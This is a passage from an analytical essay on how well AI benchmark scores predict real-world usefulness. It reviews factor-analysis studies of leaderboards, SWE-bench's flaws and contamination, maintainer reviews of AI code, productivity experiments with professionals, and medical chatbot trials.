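Much of the drop is what independent errors would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time, not far from the 85.8% that Google measured. The errors are still a problem for users. If a model always got the same few questions wrong, a company could find those and give them to a person. Occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right are much harder to plan for.

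Weaker models were far less consistent. All 12 models that the paper plots got at least one answer right in 98.5% or more of the families, but one got all four right in only 18.6%. A user who tried that model a few times and kept the best answer would greatly overestimate it.

These percentages don't estimate error rates in office work, since Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots and chose questions partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to fail them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. These errors matter more to a company that processes scanned forms than to one that drafts letters.

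### Resemblance and prediction

A benchmark's content can be enough to rule it out. If a hospital wants a model to summarize patient notes and a benchmark contains only multiple-choice questions, the hospital has good reason to look for something closer to the task. But a test's resemblance to a job doesn't show that it predicts performance on that job. Work samples, for example, resemble the job more closely than written tests of job knowledge do, but on average they predict people's job performance slightly less well.

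The difficulty is that every work sample leaves something out, and reading the tasks can't show how much the omission matters. Suppose a model's usefulness depends equally on two skills: carrying out a task that someone has fully described, and working out what the task is. A benchmark like GDPval measures mainly the skill of carrying out tasks. Assume it measures that perfectly, and let ρ be the correlation between the two skills across models. The benchmark's correlation with usefulness is then

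√((1 + ρ)/2)

The formula treats usefulness as the sum of two skills that each have a standard deviation of 1. The covariance of the sum with either skill is 1 + ρ, and the standard deviation of the sum is √(2 + 2ρ). If ρ is 0.80, the benchmark correlates 0.95 with usefulness, so leaving out half of the job hardly matters. If the skills are unrelated (ρ = 0), the correlation falls to 0.71. If developers tend to improve one skill at the expense of the other, so that ρ is −0.50, it falls to 0.50.

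A test that resembles work can still differ greatly from the job. For example, Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that Mercor paid 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

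The accountants were licensed, so an average of 37% is odd. Either the tasks were unfamiliar to them, or the grading was stricter than their employers' standards, or accounting firms catch a lot of mistakes in review. Any of these would mean that the benchmark differs from the job, even though its designers tried to copy it. Twelve people are also too few to say much about junior accountants in general.

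Barton points out that benchmark scores have risen sharply while AI seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth. This could mean that the benchmarks don't predict useful work. However, Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so productivity could lag even if a benchmark predicted perfectly. National statistics can't separate the two explanations because they don't record which model did which work. Finding ρ requires scores for many models on both kinds of task.

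## Statistical studies of model score tables

Leaderboards now list scores for hundreds of models on a dozen or more benchmarks, which is enough data to check whether models that do well on one kind of test also do well on others. Critics who make the missing-skills argument doubt that they do. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others and proposed that a single general ability explains this. Researchers now apply his methods to AI by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test.

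### How factor analysis works

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and computes the correlation between every pair of columns. Twelve benchmarks give 66 correlations. Factor analysis looks for a short explanation of all of them. In the simplest version, each model has one level of ability that nobody observes directly, and its score on a benchmark depends on that ability and on a remainder unrelated to the other benchmarks:

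score = loading × ability + remainder

A benchmark's *loading* is how strongly its scores reflect the ability. If scores and ability are measured in standard deviations, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, since ability is all they share. An analyst can therefore estimate the loadings from the correlations. For example, if three benchmarks have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 with each other, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three figures. A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the ability explains, which averages 65% in this example.

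With more benchmarks, no set of loadings fits exactly, so the analyst looks for patterns in the differences between the predicted and actual correlations. If the coding benchmarks still correlate with each other after removing the general ability, the analyst can add a second factor for coding. Because noise always leaves some pattern, a common safeguard called *parallel analysis* keeps a factor only if it explains more of the variation than the equivalent factor does in nearly all tables of random numbers of the same size.

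Some papers report the share of total variance that a factor explains, and others report its share of the *common variance*, which is the variance that all the factors explain together. The second figure is always higher, and neither shows why the benchmarks correlate.

### A strong general factor

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) is the best-known early study. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Across 12 tests of math, reading, knowledge and common sense, every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor explained 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance.

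Some of that difference comes from the tests. Benchmarks can have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less random error than people's scores. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. Nine of the 12 tests also came from the same multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, so their scores could correlate because of the shared format as well as any shared ability.

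More recent data gives similar results. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension summarizes 39 benchmarks well. "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, is a smaller pattern that this dimension doesn't capture. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks.

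### Model size

A general factor could reflect model size rather than general ability, since larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Size here means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and a model's score on the general factor.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size on scores. The data covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark of logic puzzles and language tasks. For each set, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve predicting a model's score from its size, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between question sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for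 some of the agreement, but models that beat their predicted score on one set still tend to do so on others.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor "illusory". The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in an ordinary factor analysis of his data, but only 41% in his preferred model, which controls for size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores. The largest factor also accounted for 41% when he fitted the S-shaped model without size, so the drop came from the S-shaped curve and not from controlling for size. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence of the effect of size.

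### Release date as a confounder

Developers of the leading models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so researchers studying those models control for release date instead. Release date could inflate the correlations between benchmarks, much as family background could with the SAT. Two benchmarks can correlate even if they measure unrelated skills, if those skills happened to improve over the same years.

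The formula for partial correlation shows how much this could matter. Suppose two benchmarks correlate 0.79 with each other, and each correlates 0.71 with release date. Among models of the same age, the correlation would be

(0.79 − 0.71 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.71²) = 0.58

A model in the top half on one benchmark would have a 70% chance of being in the top half on the other, down from 79%. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study.

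The effect can be much larger when progress is fast. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise by 20 points a year. Among models released at the same time, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two sets of scores correlate only 0.30. For models spread evenly over three years, the shared rise adds a variance of 300 to each benchmark, in squared points. Differences between models of the same age add 64, of which 30%, or 19, is common to both benchmarks. The correlation across all the models is then

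(300 + 19) / (300 + 64) = 0.88

For models from a six-month period, the shared rise adds a variance of only 8, and the correlation is 0.38. The first benchmark therefore predicts the second very well across models released over three years, but only weakly among competing models released within the same six months.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* also attributes some of its highest correlations to differences in release date, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) checked the correlations within shorter periods, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, programming and two levels of math.

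| Release period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 |

The figures are too uncertain to show that the general factor has weakened as developers have built models that specialize in long reasoning, as Krakauer thinks. With four models, a single correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to nearly 1, and averaging several correlations among the same four models does little to narrow that range. Some of the benchmarks had also become too easy for the best models by then, and this ceiling effect weakens correlations.

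The 0.90 correlation shows that different benchmarks can still rank models in much the same order when the models were released within about a year of each other. That group ranged from Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the weakest models in the data, to GPT-4. The correlation among models of similar age therefore depends on how much they differ in other ways, such as size and training budget, which is another example of range restriction.

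Controlling for release date can also remove part of the real relationship between exam scores and performance at office work. Newer models are better partly because developers have better data and training methods, and some of those improvements help with both exam questions and office work. If a 2026 model is better than a 2024 model at both because it reasons better, the correlation reflects a real shared skill. Controlling for date removes that improvement from the comparison, just as controlling for school quality removes some real differences in preparation from SAT scores.

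A company deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model can use the correlation across years, because the replacement would bring two years of progress, but a company choosing between models released this month needs the correlation among models of the same age. Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer trains a model specifically to raise one score. Even if exam scores and office work have always improved together, a model trained only on exams may be no better at office work.

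### Can other benchmarks predict an economic one?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most thorough study of how economic benchmarks fit this pattern. It uses data from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers in the same way. On July 6, 2026, the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 with scores on at least eight benchmarks, and analyzed twelve benchmarks.

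Zhu classifies four of the twelve as economic benchmarks. One is GDPval, the work sample that Patwardhan and colleagues built. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, they use software tools to deal with simulated customers, and τ³-Banking requires them to follow a bank's policies. The other eight cover areas such as graduate-level science, physics research, scientific programming and following instructions.

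Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and Zhu ran the main tests on those. According to file timestamps, Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds about an hour before capturing the data, but did not deposit the plan publicly until afterwards.

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor holds more than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the variance in the first factor, and more than in any other factor | 50.5% | Supported |
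| Controlling for release date lowers the first factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
| After that, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Only one factor passed parallel analysis | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than a simple average does | 81% of variance, against 77% | Supported, but only with linear methods |

The first factor is clearly dominant. It accounts for 74.5% of the common variance in a three-factor analysis, and about 65% of the total variance. All 66 correlations between benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.79.

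The third hypothesis missed its threshold by a tenth of a point, but the result is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion either way. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so controlling for date might have made no difference or more than twice the difference Zhu expected. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which left 89, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu discloses that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's 72% and 41%, but kept it because changing it after seeing the data would have defeated the purpose of fixing it in advance.

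The failed hypothesis about an economic factor matters more to buyers. Parallel analysis checks whether each factor explains more variance than a factor from random data would. Before any adjustment for date, the first factor explained as much variance as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks. The second explained only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, and random data can easily produce a second factor worth up to 1.57. After the adjustment, again only one factor passed the test. By this standard, the economic benchmarks measure much the same thing as the others.

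The result isn't conclusive, because with 96 configurations the test could miss a real but small economic factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But a hard programming benchmark and a test of factual knowledge also loaded heavily on that factor, and it overlapped with the other two. Zhu treats this pattern only as a hypothesis to test on future data.

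### Predicting scores that the analysis hasn't seen

Zhu also tested directly how well scores on each economic benchmark can be predicted from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. For each one, Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups, fitted a formula to four of the groups, and compared its predictions for the fifth with the actual scores. Repeating this for each group gave every configuration a prediction from a formula fitted without its score.

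| Information used for the prediction | Variance in economic scores explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |
| Three factors and other details of the model | 80% |

A plain average explains 77% of the variance in the economic benchmark, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.88. A model in the top half on the average would therefore have about an 84% chance of being in the top half on the economic benchmark. The three factors raise that chance to about 86%, a statistically reliable gain that few buyers would notice.

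Release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in economic scores, which supports the idea that much of the agreement between benchmarks is shared progress. The average of the other benchmarks accounts for more than half of the remaining 54%, so those benchmarks carry information about economic scores beyond how old a model is. Since most developers don't publish model sizes, some of that information may simply be that large models beat small ones.

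The first factor is supposed to summarize general ability, but on its own it explained only 11% of the variance. This is probably because the formula Zhu used to score models on each factor in this test leaves out most of what that factor shares with the others. The factors overlap heavily, so removing the overlap also removes most of the general ability, which the simple average keeps.

Three factors predicted better than the average with two linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but worse with two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. With the tree-based methods, the three factors explained about 18 to 23 percentage points less of the variance. Zhu relies on the linear methods because their predictions were the most accurate. This is reasonable, and tree-based methods often predict poorly with as few as 96 cases. However, the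 original plan didn't specify a method, so the support for this hypothesis depends partly on a later choice.

Even with linear methods, three factors also beat the average on seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by a slightly larger margin than on the economic ones. This suggests that a single number loses some information about all kinds of benchmarks, which is a good reason for leaderboards to publish separate scores.

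The eleven benchmarks used for each prediction included the other three economic ones, so the 77% can't be read as the predictive validity of exams. The predictions of GDPval scores, for example, might depend mainly on Terminal-Bench, which also has models carry out tasks. Zhu points out that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but didn't run it.

Individual models' scores could also differ a lot from their predicted scores. Three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, yet Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than its other scores predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick scored well below their predictions. A company that relied on general scores would have underrated Grok and overrated the other two for the kind of work GDPval tests.

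### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

If one factor explains most of the variation in scores, benchmarks labeled "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not measure different things. Psychologists test for this by checking whether tests of the same trait correlate strongly (*convergent validity*) and tests of different traits correlate less (*discriminant validity*).

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models on every benchmark, then set aside eight that had formatting problems or barely distinguished between the models.

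The capability benchmarks passed the first check and mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, and only summarization was distinct from the other categories. Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Many with the same label, such as bias, ranked models in almost unrelated orders. That may be because bias takes many forms, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is badly made.

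Some benchmarks seemed to measure something other than what they were named for. One bias benchmark describes two people and asks which of them is strong, when the correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might fail because it is prejudiced or because it reads carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this benchmark correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A high score may therefore mostly reflect reasoning ability, even when developers report it as evidence of fairness.

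Desai and colleagues estimated how much more strongly two benchmarks correlate when they share a subject label or a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another AI model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect. Many benchmarks may correlate partly because the same models are good at multiple choice, much as test-taking skill may help the MCAT predict licensing exams.

This makes correlations between benchmarks with different formats more informative. In Zhu's data, GDPval scores depend on whether graders prefer a model's work to another model's, and τ²-Bench scores depend on whether the model leaves a customer database in the right state. Neither task resembles answering a science question, so the strong correlations between these scores and science benchmark scores probably reflect more than a common format.

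Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so shared progress over many years can't be the whole explanation. But they didn't remove the general factor before comparing labels, so reasoning and knowledge may be distinct skills whose differences are small next to the gap between strong and weak models.

### Benchmarks written for one occupation

Hiring research suggests that tests predict better when their content is close to the job. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, checked whether the same is true of benchmarks. They wrote a 50-question benchmark for each of 43 occupations in GDPval, mostly using AI models. One model played a worker and wrote requests for help that would save time on a listed task, a stronger model checked that the requests were realistic and answerable, and a third model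 graded the answers.

Wan and colleagues ranked ten models on each occupation's benchmark and compared the ranking with GDPval's for the same occupation. The average correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, the occupation benchmarks predicted GDPval at least as well as general capability benchmarks, and seven of the nine comparisons were statistically significant. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's more than $500,000, although they have low to medium confidence in the second figure.

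This is encouraging for a company that wants a cheap test for a particular job, but a correlation of 0.67 among only ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations helps only a little, because the same ten models appear in all of them. The ten also included small, cheap models alongside much stronger ones, which makes any benchmark look like a better predictor than it would be among models of similar ability.

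The grading may have introduced a bias too. Wan and colleagues also built 143 benchmarks from real users' questions, each covering one kind of work activity. One model was clearly ahead in 37 of them, and in 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, their developers' flagship reasoning models at the time. It may have been the best at this kind of question, or the AI judge may have given higher scores to its style. Scores from human experts would help to tell these explanations apart.

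### One benchmark as the criterion for another

All these studies use benchmark scores as the outcome to be predicted. GDPval is closer to real work than a science exam is, but a GDPval score is still a test result, and none of the studies recorded whether a client accepted the work or a company saved money. These studies resemble a hiring study that compares a reasoning test with a work sample but never collects job ratings. Zhu acknowledges this limit and says that going further would require an independent measure of professional work.

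The formula for chains of correlations, which applied to the MCAT and patient care, also limits what a buyer can conclude from these results. Suppose GDPval correlates 0.50 with how useful models are to a company (an invented figure). Across Zhu's 96 configurations, the general benchmark average correlated 0.88 with economic scores. If such an average correlates equally strongly with GDPval, its correlation with usefulness must lie between 0.03 and 0.85. If its correlation with GDPval is only 0.58, as in the illustration of models of the same age, the possible range runs from −0.42 to nearly 1. A company choosing between models released in the same month would then not know from these statistics alone whether the higher-scoring model is likely to be more useful.

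## Experiments with people and expert graders

Some researchers have measured outcomes that are closer to real work than benchmark scores. They ask experts to judge a model's output, or they give workers models of different strength and measure what the workers produce. Programming is a good place to start because its best-known benchmark grades code with automated tests, and project maintainers can say whether they would accept the same code.

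### How SWE-bench marks a code change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, reuses problems that programmers have already solved. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes from an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. Software then runs tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

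In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions. The 500 problems they kept became SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers then reported scores on it as a standard measure of coding ability.

### What maintainers would accept

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes. All 296 had passed, and they came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. They said whether they would merge each change and, if not, why.

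The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR treated the shortfall as noise in the maintainers' judgment and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Before the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were a third to a half of their test scores.

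The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad one. If they accepted some bad changes, the adjusted rates are too high. The 68% is based on 47 changes, so it is also uncertain by about 7 points.

Some rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the issue. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again.

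These results show that test scores overstated how much acceptable code the models wrote, but the scores could still put the models in the right order. If maintainers rejected exactly half of every model's passing changes, for example, test scores would correlate perfectly with acceptance. A rough check is possible because METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

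| Model | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.63. That would be excellent for a hiring test, but with five models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.97, and METR warns that the horizons are unstable. GPT-5 lowers the correlation most. It came second on the tests but tied for last when judged by the maintainers, who found its code quality much worse than that of Anthropic's models. Passing tests and writing code that someone else can maintain seem to be partly separate skills.

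### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed problems had tests that required implementation details the description never mentioned. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

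OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, and its audit didn't cover the whole set. Epoch AI had put the error rate at 5 to 10%, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

These flaws make models look less capable than they are, whereas the maintainers' rejections show that tests also make them look more capable than they are. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and a small check found an exception in only 1 of 27 issues. The assumption probably becomes less accurate as models improve, because more of their remaining failures are on problems that nobody could reliably solve.

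OpenAI's other reason was contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software added a parameter the tests required.

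The two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, so an overly strict test favors memorization over skill. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected real improvement. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. FrontierCode 2.0 goes further by having maintainers write the grading criteria.

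### How bad the bad answers are

A pass rate also doesn't show how much harm the failures would do. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues examined this in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), using a statistics competition from 2016. Each competing team of statisticians with PhDs had written one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets they couldn't see. The researchers gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions twenty times. For comparison, they cite OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT 5.2 matched or beat professionals on 74.9% of GDPval tasks.

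Three of the twenty programs didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, while an effect of 0.8 standard deviations usually counts as large. Perrett and colleagues traced the extreme errors to subtle conceptual mistakes in the code.

Anyone who saw an estimate that large would throw it away, so I worry more about the less obvious mistakes. Nearly all the programs gave 95% ranges that contained the true answer less than 95% of the time, and a manager would have no way to notice. The study tested one model on one specialized task, and people who enter competitions are probably better than the average statistician, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 compares with an ordinary analyst. It also can't show whether GDPval ranks models correctly, because that would require testing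 several models.

### Giving professionals stronger and weaker models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the Yale economist Merali compared 13 AI models. He recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific, after screening out about 90% of applicants. He randomly assigned each person to one of the models or to no AI. Each person did one task from their profession, such as revising a report, analyzing the results of an A/B test or evaluating vendor contracts. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced peer graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

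People finished about 8% faster for each year later that their model was released. This supports benchmarks indirectly, because benchmark scores also rise with release date. But Merali's predictors were release date and the computing power used in training, not benchmark scores, so release date could again be a confounder.

The 8% estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 15%. Merali counted the people without AI, about a third of the sample, as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The estimate therefore mixes the benefit of having a newer model with the benefit of having any model. This can be misleading. In the paper's data on quality, grades on analytical tasks seem to rise by 0.38 points for each year of model progress when the no-AI group is included, but among people who had AI, grades had no relationship with the model's training compute.

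Among AI users alone, the results for time taken are inconclusive. Ten times more training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the interval runs from 16% less to 6% more.

One of Merali's headline figures, an 81% rise in base pay per minute from having any AI, has a similar weakness. It is the gain divided by the baseline from a regression with controls. The simple averages give a rise of about 50%, and much of that must come from people who finished very quickly, because the average time per task fell by only about 6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

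Merali then had the models do the analytical tasks by themselves and gave their work to the same kind of graders.

| Who did the analytical tasks | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| People with AI, whichever model they had | About 4.3 |
| Weakest models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0 to above 6 |

Ten times more training compute raised the grades for the models' own work by about half a point. People improved the weakest models' drafts but made the strongest models' work worse. Someone with a strong model could presumably have pasted in the task, submitted the answer and earned the bonus in minutes. Most people must have asked for something else or made the answer worse by editing it. Merali concludes that people limit how much of a model's ability reaches the final product.

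That may depend on the job. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that ten times more training compute made people 12.3% faster and also raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. A better translation may be easier to recognize and leave unedited than a better strategy report.

In the consultants' experiment, AI helped much less with tasks that needed other software, such as building a Gantt chart in a spreadsheet. This result is already dated, because participants had only a text chatbot and current agents can operate spreadsheets.

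### Chatbots and medical decisions

The gap between a model working alone and a person using it can be much wider in medicine. In an April 2025 study, separate from the review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues tested how well members of the public did with chatbots on medical cases. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy in that study fell from about 95% when the models read the written cases to about 35% when laypeople had to pass on the information. The models tested are now several generations old.

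The 95% would be a misleading guide to how well a public health service would work, but the models' medical knowledge may not have been the problem. A person might leave out the symptom that matters, describe it badly, or overlook the right suggestion among several. Breda and colleagues mainly blame the information that people gave.

Their own experiment, run through the Fitbit app, tested whether a chatbot can draw that information out. They randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user first, with questions from medical training or questions of their own choosing. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing agents were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. On 517 of these cases,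 the agents' lists of five possible diagnoses included the right one more often than lists by clinicians who had read the same conversations.

The underlying model was not the latest even then, and the improvement came from a change in instructions. No benchmark of medical questions would have detected it. But the experiment measured the agent's diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether people went on to make better decisions. The clinicians also had only a transcript and couldn't ask questions themselves.

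Models may also be less accurate at deciding which kind of care someone needs than at diagnosis. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek help. Language models alone were right 57.8 to 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.3 to 62.4% for laypeople. That is a modest advantage for systems that score over 90% on licensing questions, although the review predates current models.

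The answer format also affects how well models score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on 60 cases written in everyday language. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency 84.4% of the time when they had to answer with one letter, which few patients would want, and 78.7% of the time when they could answer freely.

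Trials with trained users have found clear gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly gave half of 68 students access to a language model. Those with access diagnosed cases correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with access made the correct diagnosis, while none of the others did. The cases were written, so the students didn't have to work out which symptoms to report.

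*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a smaller gain for 46 physicians, who got 70.8% of cases right alone and 82.6% with a model. When the model was right, physicians who had been wrong switched 34% of the time if no cited source seemed to support the advice, and 77% of the time if one did. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer 92% of the time without such a source, and 35% of the time with one. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, so some may have said yes because the advice had already persuaded them.

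### Why the results differ

These studies varied different things.

| Study | What differed | What stayed the same | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Five models | Issues, and one attempt at each | Whether a maintainer would merge the change |
| Merali, professionals | 13 models or none, at random | Tasks, pay, text-only chatbot | Time taken, and grades from peers |
| Breda and colleagues | Five ways of interviewing, at random | Underlying family of models | Whether the agent's list included the clinician's diagnosis |
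| Medical students | A model or none, at random | Three or so written cases | Correct diagnosis |

Only METR and Merali compared models of different strength, which is necessary to find out whether a higher-scoring model is more useful. A trial of one model against no model can show that the model helps, but not whether models with higher benchmark scores help more.

The tasks also differ in how closely they resemble ordinary work. METR's maintainers reviewed real issues from their own projects, but the issues were old and the maintainers didn't have their usual automated checks. Merali's professionals had no clients or colleagues to consult. Breda and colleagues' participants had real symptoms, so their study had the most realistic input of the four, but nobody used the agent's diagnosis in their care.

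Even with the same model and the same cases, the gain depends on how people use the advice. Let *a* be the share of a model's useful corrections that people adopt, and *s* the share of its mistakes that they resist. Then

gain = P(person wrong, model right) × a − P(person right, model wrong) × (1 − s)

Suppose physicians are right 71% of the time alone, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The formula gives physicians a gain of about 15 points at the rates for advice that seemed well supported (*a* = 0.77, *s* = 0.35) and about 8 points at the rates for unsupported advice (*a* = 0.34, *s* = 0.92). If the model is right only 60% of the time, physicians lose about 5 points at the first pair of rates and gain about 4 at the second.

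A benchmark score can estimate how often the model is right, but not *a* or *s*, which depend on the user, the presentation and the stakes. So one study can find that a strong model helps students enormously while another finds that the public does badly with a model that answers correctly on its own. To find where the loss occurs, researchers have to test the model alone, people alone and people with the model on the same cases. The trial in Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* nearly does this. It randomly assigns members of the public in China to the DeepSeek model or a search engine, records their first guess without help, and compares them with the model alone and with doctors.

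## Evidence from models in everyday use

In most of those experiments, researchers chose the tasks. In everyday use, people choose their own tasks, but they also choose the model, which can distort comparisons. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) gives an example from the code-hosting site GitHub. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that named Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Claude Fable 5, the stronger model on benchmarks. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap fell to 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the difference came from who used each model and in which projects.

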